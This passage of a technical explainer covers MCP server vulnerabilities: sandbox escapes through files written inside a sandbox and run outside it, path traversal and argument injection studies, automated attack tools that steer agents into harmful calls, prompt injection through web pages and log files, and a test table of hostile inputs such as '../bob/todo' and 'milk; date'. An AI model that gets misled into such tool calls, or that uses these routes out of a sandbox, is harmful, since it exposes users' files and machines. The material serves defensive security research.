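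A sandbox around the tool that writes the file doesn't stop a second program outside the sandbox from running the attacker's command. OpenAI warns that scripts, build steps and shell startup files written inside the sandbox may later run outside it. If the second program is in the same sandbox, the command gains no new access. If the second program is an MCP server outside the sandbox, or Alice's own terminal, the command runs with all her permissions.

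### Protecting settings inside the allowed directory

For this reason, several products forbid changes to certain files inside the directory where the agent may otherwise write. The editor Zed blocks writes to `.git`, and its agent may not even ask the user for an exception, since scripts placed there would run outside the sandbox. The table lists the main protected files for commands in three products:

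| Product | Files that sandboxed commands can't change |
|---|---|
| Codex | Everything in `.git`, and in `.codex` and `.agents` if those directories exist |
| Claude Code | Git's settings and hooks, Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files, editor settings |
| Zed | Everything in `.git` |

If `.git` is a pointer file, like the one that bypassed the Git server's containment check, Codex makes the directory it points to read-only too.

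Protecting all of `.git` is simple, but it stops a sandboxed command from making a commit, because Git also records new versions there. Claude Code permits commits by protecting only particular files, so Anthropic has to find every file that could cause trouble. The list of protected paths already includes `HEAD`, `objects` and `refs` at the top of the project, because together they would turn the project directory into a repository with its own settings. It also includes any top-level file called `config`, so a sandboxed command can't change that file even if the project uses it for something harmless.

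When the sandbox builds its list also matters. On macOS, Anthropic's separate runtime checks these rules at each write, so they also cover repositories the agent creates during a session. On Linux, the runtime builds the list once at launch and doesn't protect the settings of repositories created later. Cyata's combination depended on a new repository, so Anthropic's advice to review whatever an unattended session has created is especially relevant on Linux.

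NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, recommends blocking writes to configuration files, wherever those files are. The aim is right, but the rule has to apply to every tool that can write. In Claude Code, the sandbox's list doesn't apply to MCP servers, so it would not have stopped the official Filesystem server from writing the settings in Cyata's example.

The notes server doesn't need such a list if it keeps settings and notes in different places. Suppose its developer adds a tool that records old versions of Alice's notes with Git. Git can store its history and settings in `/srv/history/alice` while the notes stay in `/srv/notes/alice`. The process that runs `save_note` can access only the notes, and the process that runs Git always gets the location of the history from the server's configuration. `save_note` then can't change Git's settings, even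 if its check on the note's name fails.

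## How common these faults are and how they are found

An advisory shows that one server had a fault but doesn't show how many others have it. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined large numbers of MCP servers. The share they found affected ranges from under 1% to over 40%, mostly because the researchers chose their servers differently and counted different things. Several of the counts include path traversal, but there is hardly any data on argument injection.

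### Tracing a value through the source code

Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public GitHub repositories and kept the 39,884 that contained an MCP server in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their system, VIPER-MCP, first uses CodeQL, a program that answers queries about source code, to trace each tool argument through the handler. The researchers listed 93 functions for JavaScript and TypeScript and 274 for Python that an attacker would want to control, such as those that open files, start programs or send web requests. CodeQL raises an alert if a value can get from the tool call to one of these functions without passing a check that it recognizes. In `read_note`, it would trace `name` through the joined path to `open`.

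Such an alert can be wrong, so VIPER-MCP tries to exploit the reported fault. One language model writes a request, an agent acts on it, and monitoring code in the server records whether the value reached the dangerous function. Other model calls score the attempt and rewrite the request for the next round. In the large scan, Sun and colleagues counted a vulnerability only if the attempt had an observable effect, such as returning the contents of a file.

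They found 106 new vulnerabilities this way, and 67 had CVE numbers when the paper appeared. The paper doesn't divide all 106 by type, but its list of CVE entries gives a type for each. The list has 66 rows rather than 67:

| Type of fault | Python | JavaScript or TypeScript | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 7 | 27 | 34 |
| Path traversal | 12 | 11 | 23 |
| Request forgery (making the server contact an address the attacker picks) | 2 | 6 | 8 |
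| Request forgery and path traversal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Path traversal accounts for about a third of the entries. The programming language may partly explain the command injections. Node.js's `exec` always passes its command to a shell, while Python's `subprocess.run` does so only when `shell=True` is set.

Argument injection has no row because VIPER-MCP doesn't treat it as a separate type. It follows values into both the program name and the argument list of Node.js's `spawn`, so a few of the 34 command injections could be argument injections. It would probably have missed the `git_diff` fault in the reference Git server, because GitPython's functions aren't on its list for Python.

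Sun and colleagues measured VIPER-MCP's error rates on 260 servers. Half had known vulnerabilities, and two security experts had checked the other half and found none. VIPER-MCP detected 120 of the 130 vulnerable servers, but this somewhat overstates its accuracy, because it had originally found 67 of them itself. The researchers attribute the ten misses to types of fault that the system doesn't model, such as SQL injection. If so, all ten were among the other 63 servers, and the miss rate there was 16% rather than the reported 7.7%. VIPER-MCP raised no false alarms on the 130 clean servers, which is a good result but is also compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%.

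A scan could also report far fewer vulnerabilities in the same code if it used different language models. In a separate test on the same 130 vulnerable servers, the best of 25 combinations of smaller models triggered 88 vulnerabilities. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to write and score the attacks, the system triggered two at most, because the model usually refused.

### Sending unusual values to a running tool

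Fuzzing is automatic testing with many unusual inputs. A conventional fuzzer detects faults by checking for crashes, but a handler that opens Bob's list for Alice runs without any error, so the fuzzer needs another way to recognize a wrong result.

*ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) takes the rule from the tool's own description. For example, one tool in the sample takes a screenshot of "the webpage" at a given address. Its code accepts any valid address, including one that starts with `file:`, for which it returns a picture of a file on the server's disk. The schema allows this, but a local file isn't a webpage, so *ToFu* counts it as a fault.

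ToFu has 74 checks, called sanitizers. A language model reads the tool's description, selects the checks that apply, and writes about 11 starting inputs. The fuzzer then varies these for a minute, at roughly 43 calls per second. The model doesn't decide whether a call was a violation. In Python servers, ToFu can record which files the tool opens and test whether they are inside the permitted directory. JavaScript servers run in a separate process where ToFu can't observe file access, so it relies on the tool's response. If the tool should have refused `../../etc/passwd` but returned a normal result, ToFu reports a violation.

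A normal result is weaker evidence than a recorded file. A handler that keeps only the last part of a name would accept `../bob/todo`, return Alice's own `todo`, and look as if it had failed the test. The authors therefore reviewed all 508 reports by hand. They rejected 103 as not vulnerable, about one in five, and removed 152 duplicates. This left 253 vulnerabilities:

| Type of fault | Vulnerabilities |
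|---|---|
| Returning part of the input unescaped | 115 |
| Path traversal | 64 |
| Adding false lines to a log | 58 |
| Request forgery | 7 |
| Sending out data from sensitive files | 5 |
| Command injection | 3 |
| Leaving a temporary file behind | 1 |

The paper also reports 343 affected tools and 118 affected servers. Vulnerabilities, tools and servers are three ways of counting the same faults. If `read_note` and `save_note` both used one faulty function to build their paths, that would be one vulnerability, two tools and one server. The 64 path traversals can therefore affect at most 64 of the 273 servers in the test, or 23%. The 118 affected servers, or 43%, include servers whose only fault was an unescaped reply or a forged log line.

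The 273 servers offer 3,405 tools, but only about 1,500 ran in each of the complete test runs that were later compared. The 343 affected tools are 10% of all the tools, but about 23% of those that ran.

The 273 servers are also not typical. The researchers started with 13,875 entries in a public data set, required at least ten stars on GitHub, and found 1,404 repositories with tools in Python or JavaScript. They could install and start 482 of these. In 273, at least one tool completed a call without being stopped by a missing password or service. The sample therefore favors self-contained servers, such as note stores and file converters, over those that need an account with another service. The tools of self-contained servers handle local files more often, which probably raises the share of servers with path traversal.

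ToFu checks for argument injection only in Python servers, and that check flagged nothing in the first complete run. This is little evidence of how common the fault is. The 273 servers include mcp-server-kubernetes, the TypeScript server whose `port_forward` tool split its arguments at spaces, and ToFu had no check that could have recognized the fault there, whichever version the researchers installed.

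### Registries and live servers

*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports 833 vulnerable servers. The researchers collected 67,057 servers in June and July 2025 from six registries, the websites where users look for MCP servers. The ratio of the two numbers, 1.2%, isn't a meaningful rate because the researchers scanned code from only four of the registries, which had 52,539 entries in total. Some entries also lead to the same repository, and others to deleted repositories or to servers without tools.

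Li and Gao report vulnerability rates from 1.2% for the registry MCP Store to 4.44% for mcp.so. These rates match the number of vulnerable servers divided by what the paper calls the number of extracted tools, which for mcp.so is 377 divided by 8,484. If the second number does count tools, the rates don't give the share of servers that are vulnerable.

To find the vulnerabilities, they ran Semgrep, a scanner that searches code for known risky patterns, with its default rules, and checked whether each match was inside a tool. They inspected 41 of the 377 servers from mcp.so by hand and confirmed 37. That is 90%, but with such a small sample the true share of correct reports could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. They didn't measure how many vulnerable servers the scanner missed, and they didn't separate path traversal from other faults.

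Code in a repository may never run anywhere. Padilla instead looked for servers reachable over the internet in July 2026, confirmed 640 and tested 414. He found 68 vulnerabilities that he considered worth reporting, including SQL injection, request forgery and, on several servers, path traversal through a pagination cursor. A server that returns a long list in parts sends a cursor with each part, and the client sends it back to get the next part. Clients are supposed to return the cursor unchanged, so a developer can easily forget that it is outside input. Sun and colleagues looked only at tool arguments, so they would not have found this fault.

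Padilla sometimes accepted weaker proof than Sun and colleagues did in VIPER-MCP. In one case of request forgery, the evidence he gives is that the server took 11.9 seconds to answer instead of 0.3. His summary of earlier work also needs checking, because it lists VIPER-MCP as having no live testing or disclosure, when the study included both.

Which servers are live changes quickly. Of those Padilla confirmed in his third round, 41.6% had disappeared three days later, so a percentage from July 2026 may not describe the servers online a month afterwards.

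### Why the figures can't be averaged

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Result | Path traversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Faults that an agent triggered with an observable effect | 106 vulnerabilities | 23 of 66 listed, plus one mixed |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that ran | Behavior that breaks the tool's implied rules | 253 vulnerabilities in 118 servers | 64 |
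| Li and Gao | Code from four registries | Risky code patterns inside tools | 833 servers | Not separated |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | Faults found by sending requests | 68 vulnerabilities | On several servers |

Averaging these results would be misleading because some count vulnerabilities and others count servers. Some also cover repositories that may not start, while others cover servers that a researcher had running. The samples overlap too, so adding the totals would count some code twice. At least three repositories, including directus-mcp, are both on Sun and colleagues' CVE list and among Ananto and colleagues' 273 servers.

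Even on identical servers, the method changes the answer enormously. Ananto and colleagues ran five other analyzers on their 273 servers:

| Method | Reason for flagging a server | Servers flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 reviewing each tool | The model judges a tool vulnerable | 119 | 44% |
| ToFu | A fault that the authors reproduced | 118 | 43% |
| CodeQL with its extended security queries | Any alert in the code | 95 | 35% |
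| ToolFuzz | An agent can't use a tool correctly | 92 | 34% |
| VIPER-MCP, first stage | A traced path to a dangerous function | 48 | 18% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | A suspicious description, or one that doesn't match the code | 46 | 17% |
| VIPER-MCP, second stage | An attack that its agent confirmed | 11 | 4% |

Selective quoting could make the ecosystem look safe, at 4%, or alarming, at 75%, which counts everything that at least one method flagged. The comparison also favors ToFu, because the sample includes only servers that ToFu could run and only ToFu's reports went through the full manual review.

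The bottom row shows how much the results depend on the definition used. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose purpose is to run code, but four of the 11 confirmed attacks were in such tools, including one called `python_repl`. VIPER-MCP's automatic judge had accepted them anyway. The earlier test found no false alarms in 130 clean servers, which is compatible with this result but suggests that those servers contained few tools of this kind.

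### What each method misses

| Method | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing plus attack (VIPER-MCP) | 0 of 130 clean servers | 10 of 130 vulnerable servers |
| Fuzzing (ToFu) | 103 of 508 reports | No overall figure |
| Code patterns (Semgrep) | 4 of 41 flagged servers | Not measured |
| Judging descriptions (Cisco MCP Scanner) | 32 of 130 clean servers | 95 of 130 vulnerable servers |

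Only the false-alarm figures in the first and last rows can be compared with each other. Both come from Sun and colleagues' test and are shares of clean servers, while the figures in the middle rows are shares of reports or flagged servers.

Source-code tracing works on code that is hard to run, and it can follow a value down a branch that a fuzzer might never reach. But it has to judge a check without running it. An analysis that accepts any path the code has resolved and compared would have missed the flaw in the Filesystem server's prefix test. Ananto and colleagues found that many CodeQL alerts had nothing to do with a tool's arguments, including most of the 59 it raised on one server for Google Workspace.

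A fuzzer runs the check, so it can expose a faulty one if it tries the right value, but the tool has to run first. ToFu called all 123 tools on a server for the content management system Sitecore, and only one ever succeeded because the rest needed a login. The review by Claude Sonnet 5 flagged four of those tools for putting an unescaped item identifier into the path of a web request, a fault that ToFu could not have reached.

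ToFu tests each call separately, so it can't find combinations such as Cyata's, in which one tool writes a setting that another then uses. Its results also vary between identical runs. Three such runs each produced between 427 and 436 reports before manual review, but only 342 were common to all three. Longer runs found 22 of the 253 vulnerabilities that shorter ones had missed, when the researchers fuzzed 34 of the servers for up to a day. They didn't run these longer tests on the other 239 servers.

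Applying all 74 checks to every tool more than doubled the number of reports, and over 90% of those on newly flagged tools were false. It also revealed 13 real faults that the normal selection had missed, but none was a path traversal. Without the language model's selection, reports of path traversal fell from about 100 to none. The string `../bob/todo` is a bad note name but a good search term, so a fuzzer needs information about what the parameter means to classify it correctly.

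Judging a tool by its description is cheap and works when the code is unavailable. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3,007 of the 18,770 servers in the official MCP registry offered neither a package nor a link to their source code. The paper's system, MCPSEC, read only the descriptions of 177 tools and identified 94 of the 95 that testing had confirmed as vulnerable, at an average cost of $1.65 per server.

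That success was with prompt injection, which suits the method unusually well because a tool described as fetching web pages has to pass outside text to the model, whatever its code looks like. For path traversal, the description of a note-reading tool implies that it opens a file, but not whether the handler checks the path first. Descriptions can therefore suggest which tools to test for path traversal, but the test itself needs the code or a running server. The 94 of 95 should also be read alongside the number of false alarms, since a program that called all 177 tools vulnerable would have found all 95.

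### Tests for a new tool

A developer has the code, a working server and the necessary passwords, so most of the obstacles above don't apply. A useful test needs the same parts as one of ToFu's checks: a parameter to test, a value to send, the correct result, and a way to observe what happened. The test should call the handler directly, not through an agent.

```python
def must_refuse(name):
    assert read_note("shopping") == "milk"    # the tool works
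    try:
        read_note(name)
    except Refused:                           # the handler's own error
        return
    raise AssertionError("accepted " + name)
```

The first line matters because a server that can't start or log in also rejects every bad value. The test accepts only the handler's own error for the same reason. If `../alice2/todo` causes a "file not found" error, the handler tried to open the file and would have returned it had it existed.

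Tests that write or delete files should run in a disposable container. While fuzzing, Ananto and colleagues caused one server to delete files outside its workspace on the test machine and another to follow a path out of its notes directory.

The list below is for the notes server, with Alice logged in. Bob has a note called `todo`, whose identifier is `n43`, and no note has the identifier `n99`. The last two rows assume the server also has Git tools.

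| Fault | What to send | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Parent directory | The name `../bob/todo` | Refuse |
| Absolute path | The name `/srv/notes/bob/todo` | Refuse |
| Windows separator | The name `..\bob\todo` | Refuse on every system |
| Encoded path | The name `%2e%2e%2fbob%2ftodo` | Refuse, or report that there is no such note |
| Comparing paths as text | The name `../alice2/todo` | Refuse |
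| Symbolic link | The name `team`, a link to a file outside | Refuse |
| Name collision | Save `work/todo`, then `garden/todo` | Keep two notes, or refuse; never overwrite |
| Planted settings | Save a note called `.git` | Refuse |
| Path in an identifier | The identifier `../n43` | Refuse before opening anything |
| Another user's record | The identifier `n43` | Give the same error as for `n99` |
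| Identifier in a web request | The identifier `..` | Refuse and send no request |
| Argument injection | A search for `--help` | Return only lines that contain `--help` |
| Splitting at spaces | A search for `milk --help` | Return only lines with that exact text |
| Command injection | A search for `milk; date` | Return only lines with that exact text |
| Option as a Git revision | The revision `--version` | Refuse |
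| Git pointer file | A subdirectory whose `.git` file names an outside repository | Refuse |

For tools that write files, the developer should also compare Bob's directory before and after each test, because a handler can overwrite a file and still return an error.

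## Who should check the value

The tests for the notes server all require the handler to reject a bad value. Some developers and vendors would leave that job to somebody else. The value passes through a host, and usually a protocol library, between the model and the handler. Either could be given the job, as could the user who chose to install the tool.

### The argument for the handler

The usual argument for checking the value in the handler has three premises. An attacker can steer the model, so its output deserves no more trust than a stranger's. The schema gives a value's type but not its meaning, so a program that has only the schema can't tell good strings from bad ones. Only the handler combines the value with a directory or a command, so nothing before it can determine which file will open or which option will apply. If the premises are true, only the handler can limit which files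 and options the model can use.

Ananto and colleagues come close to this position. They want developers to treat a tool's description as a contract that the tool's own code enforces, without relying on the model or on the software that forwards its calls. Anthropic asks the same of developers who use its memory tool. According to its documentation, *Memory tool*, Claude requests file operations under `/memories`, but the developer's application carries them out. The developer's handler "must reject paths outside /memories", and this and other safeguards are "your responsibility".

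### Models that rewrite values and models that repeat them

Sun and colleagues found that models often turned an attacker's suspicious arguments into harmless ones. With the lanhu-mcp server, the model put an ordinary project number back into the web address. The context-sync server inserts a file path into a shell command, and an attack on it works only if certain punctuation arrives intact. The model first supplied a normal file path and in later attempts escaped the punctuation, which made it harmless.

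The rewriting delayed these attacks but didn't stop them. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds of rewording for lanhu-mcp and eight for context-sync. After each round, it could inspect what had reached the server. An attacker couldn't do that on Alice's machine, but both servers are open source, so an attacker could run their own copy and refine the wording there.

Using a different model as the agent made little difference. In one test on 130 vulnerable servers, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks and each of five models served as the agent. The attacks succeeded on 83 to 88 servers. The count was 83 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which had mostly refused to write such attacks. It apparently recognized a request to build an attack far more readily than the attack itself. The five models were mostly small or inexpensive, and a stronger one might resist more of the attacks, although VIPER-MCP's attacks also succeeded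 in the large scan, which used GPT-5.4.

Ananto and colleagues report that models will also repeat a complete tool call that someone else wrote. The framework (the software that runs the agent) then treats the repeated text as the model's own decision and calls the tool with those values unchanged. They say they reproduced this in six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

The published transcript covers only LangGraph with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model instructed to decline dangerous requests. The model declined at first. When asked again, it produced the call, LangGraph ran it immediately, and the model refused only after the tool had returned. The tools in this test did nothing. One transcript can't establish how often this happens or whether larger models behave the same way, but it shows that a correctly formatted call is no evidence that the model judged it safe.

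The two findings are compatible because a model may repair a value in one conversation and copy it unchanged in the next. The handler's developer can't predict which it will do. Anthropic similarly states in its documentation that Claude "usually refuses" to write sensitive information to memory files, and advises developers who want stronger guarantees to add validation.

### Three hosts and a server with a known fault

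*MCPSECBENCH* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three hosts would use a server with a known path traversal fault. The hosts were Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, an OpenAI setup with GPT-4.1, and the editor Cursor with its automatic choice of model. The study made 15 attempts on each host. It counted a refusal only if the host or model detected the attempt and declined it, and recorded other failures as technical errors.

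They then repeated the test with two added defenses. MCIP has a second model judge the calls, while FAN mainly sets rules in advance. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Host | Added defense | File read | Refused | Technical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | None | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| OpenAI | None | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Cursor | None | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| Claude Desktop | MCIP | 0 | 15 | 0 |
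| OpenAI | MCIP | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| Cursor | MCIP | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Desktop | FAN | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| OpenAI | FAN | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Cursor | FAN | 0 | 15 | 0 |

Without an added defense, the hosts refused one attempt in 45. The OpenAI setup had the fewest successful reads, but all 15 of its failures were technical errors rather than refusals. Across the hosts, such errors included "file not found", which would disappear if the attacker guessed the right path.

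The hosts may have had little reason to refuse. In a published example, the user asks Cursor for `../README.md`, which is a normal request on one's own computer and doesn't indicate which directory the server's author meant to protect. Claude Desktop did refuse all 15 attempts to run commands through a server with a command injection fault, so it could recognize a more obvious attack. The Cursor example also casts doubt on the test itself, because Cursor replied that the file wasn't in the workspace, so it may have used its own file tool and never called the faulty server.

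Both defenses raised the number of refusals considerably, but Yang and colleagues measured only attacks, so their figures don't show how many ordinary requests the defenses would also refuse. Opus 4.5 and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

The request came from the user in these attempts, as it did in the LangGraph transcript. In a separate test, Yang and colleagues hid an instruction in a log file and asked each host to process the file. Of the 45 attempts, nine succeeded, the hosts refused two, and 34 ended in technical errors.

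### What a description adds to the schema

The schema for `read_note` declares only a string, but the description "Name of the note" gives a reader a much better idea of what belongs there. ToFu relies on such descriptions to select its security checks. A program outside the handler can therefore often infer that a value should name a file in some permitted directory.

It can't infer which directory, because that depends on where somebody installed the tool, so Ananto and colleagues had to take the directory from each server's configuration. Likewise, no description of `read_note` would mention `/srv/notes/alice`, since the server uses a different directory for Bob.

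Developers can also use tool descriptions to influence the model. Ananto and colleagues cite a 2026 project that rewrites them to steer agents away from unsafe calls. This may reduce accidents, but only to the extent that the model follows the text. Anthropic tells Claude in the memory tool's description that it can't delete the memory directory itself, but still instructs developers in the documentation to reject such a request.

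### Where the path finally leads

If the host and the notes server run on the same laptop, the host could resolve the path before forwarding the call. But it would have to join the name to the directory the same way the handler does, and a later version of the server might do that differently. If the server runs elsewhere, the host can't access the files, so it can't detect that `team` is a symbolic link.

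The handler can't always determine the destination either. In the flaw with the nested `.git` file, the Git server checked a path correctly, but Git then followed a pointer to another repository. The operating system can enforce a limit without interpreting the values if Alice has her own process. If one process serves everybody, the handler has to distinguish Alice's calls from Bob's because the operating system can't.

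The claim that only the handler can enforce the limit is therefore too strong for a server with separate processes, but correct for a shared one. It also covers only some of the ways a call can be wrong:

| Place for a check | Information available there | Information usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The user's request, the conversation, results from other tools | The server's files, and how the handler uses the value |
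| Protocol library on the server | The declared parameters and the login | What the handler does with the value afterwards |
| Handler | The login and the path or argument it builds | Whether the user, the model or a web page supplied the value |
| User | Which files are private | The code, and most of the individual calls |

### The case for the host

A host can stop calls that a correct handler would accept. Suppose Alice asks for a summary of a web page as a new note, and the page steers the model into replacing her diary instead. The handler would accept the call because the name `diary` is valid, the directory is hers, and the server has a tool for editing existing notes. The host has the whole conversation, which shows that Alice asked for a new note and that the name came from the page.

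One policy in the host can also cover every server that Alice installs, including those their developers no longer maintain. The refusals in the tests of MCIP and FAN suggest that a defense outside the server can block many attacks on an unfixed fault.

Asking Alice for approval is less dependable. An edit to `diary` looks normal unless the approval prompt shows that the name came from a web page. She can't judge `team` by looking at it, because the danger is in a link on the disk. If the server is on the internet, Bob can call it without using a host. A host is well placed to decide whether Alice wants a call, but it can't guarantee where the path ends.

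### The case for the protocol and its libraries

If every tool needs a containment check, thousands of people have to write the same few lines correctly. Sun and colleagues propose three measures that the protocol's own software could provide:

- a compulsory layer that rejects arguments matching known attack patterns
- permissions that limit which dangerous functions each tool may use
- tracking of unchecked values while the server runs

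Pattern matching seems the weakest of these. A layer that rejected every `../` would block Alice's search for her note on file paths, and it would accept `team`. Permissions fit better because `read_note` never needs to start another program, but permission to open files doesn't determine whose files the tool may open.

A library could instead let the developer declare what a parameter means. In this hypothetical version, the handler never receives a file name:

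```python
notes = AllowedDirectory("/srv/notes/alice")

@tool
def read_note(note: FileIn(notes)):    # the library checks and opens it
    return note.read()
```

The library would resolve the name, refuse it if it led outside the allowed directory, and give the handler an open file. The check would still run on the server, where the files are, but the notes tool's developer wouldn't have to write it. The argument for checking in the handler is a much stronger reason to run the check on the server than to have the tool's developer write it.

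Yang and colleagues describe roots as an MCP feature that restricts a server to particular resources. The host supplies the list of directories, but the server's code has to enforce it, so a handler that doesn't check the list can still open anything the server's account can read.

Anthropic already supplies some shared code, the ready-made memory tools in its Python and TypeScript SDKs. Their faulty path checks show that shared code can spread a mistake to many applications, though one new release then fixes every application that upgrades.

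Developers who write their own handler have to work from Anthropic's suggested safeguards, which are checking that paths start with `/memories`, resolving them and confirming that they stay inside that directory, rejecting traversal patterns, watching for encoded ones, and using the language's built-in path functions. Someone who applied only the first suggestion would repeat the TypeScript fault, because `/memories-old` also starts with `/memories`. The list doesn't cover the Python fault, which was to check the resolved path and then open the original one.

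The sample handlers for Go, PHP and Ruby skip path validation because they keep the "files" in memory. The documentation points this out, but a developer who replaces that storage with real files has to remember to add the check. Anthropic's programmers made two different mistakes in this small check, which is a good reason not to ask every developer to write their own.

### A dispute over local server configuration

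In April 2026 the security company OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about how much a protocol library should prevent. The values at issue come from the configuration of a local MCP server, not from a model's tool call. This configuration contains the command that starts the server, such as `uvx mcp-server-git`.

According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers began with GPT Researcher, a program that let users add a server by entering a command and its arguments. The machine running it executed any command users entered, even when no MCP server started. The researchers traced this behavior through a LangChain library to Anthropic's original MCP code.

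LangChain and Anthropic both called the behavior expected. Anthropic argued that it wasn't a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". It later updated its security policy to advise caution with local server connections, and emphasized that developers are responsible for securing their code.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* attributes the problem to "an architectural design decision" rather than a traditional coding error. Its researchers argue that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to find and fix the same flaw. They report ten CVEs rated high or critical. They also say they executed commands on six official services of real companies and helped to patch many projects.

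The two sides mostly describe different installations. On Alice's laptop, a configuration that starts a program gives her no power she didn't already have, and the library couldn't run local servers without starting programs. A website that accepts the command from a visitor lets that visitor run programs on somebody else's machine. The library receives the same kind of string in both cases. Anthropic's reply about approving a file change applies to the laptop, but the website's owner may never see a request for approval.

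OX Security estimates the exposure at more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. Those numbers indicate how widely people use the code, but many of these installations may never accept a command from a stranger.

A safer default seems possible, in which the library accepts only server names from a list that the application's developer wrote and offers a separate, clearly labeled function for arbitrary commands. The developer of a website would then have to choose the risky behavior deliberately, but existing applications might stop working. Jake Moore of the security company ESET told ITPro that the refusal to patch suggests a fix would be hard to make without breaking functionality.

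### What the user can decide

The user who installs a tool decides which directories it can reach, which account it uses and which other servers run beside it. Only the user knows which files matter most. But the user can't supply a check that is missing from the code. For example, setting the Git server's `--repository` option correctly didn't help, because the server ignored it.

Only the maintainers could repair that option for everyone, and at first they didn't treat the report as a vulnerability. Cyata gives these dates:

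| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the first report |
|---|---|---|
| June 24 | Cyata reports the unchecked repository path and the `git_init` fault | 0 |
| June 25 | Anthropic marks the report as informative | 1 |
| July 6 | Cyata reports the argument injection and code execution | 12 |
| July 24 | Anthropic reopens the report | 30 |
| September 10 | Anthropic accepts the report | 78 |
| December 17 | Anthropic commits a fix, and the faults receive CVE numbers | 176 |

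Eleven weeks passed between the first response and the acceptance, and another 14 before the December fix. Cyata doesn't give Anthropic's reasons, so the first response isn't evidence that the company expected hosts or users to check the path. The repairs were all in the server's own code.

During those six months, Alice could have protected her diary, even without knowing about the fault, by running the server in a container that held only her recipes. That is a lot to expect of someone who just wants to connect a Git tool, but a host could do much of it for her. The host already starts the local server, and could then prompt her to choose which directory to make available.
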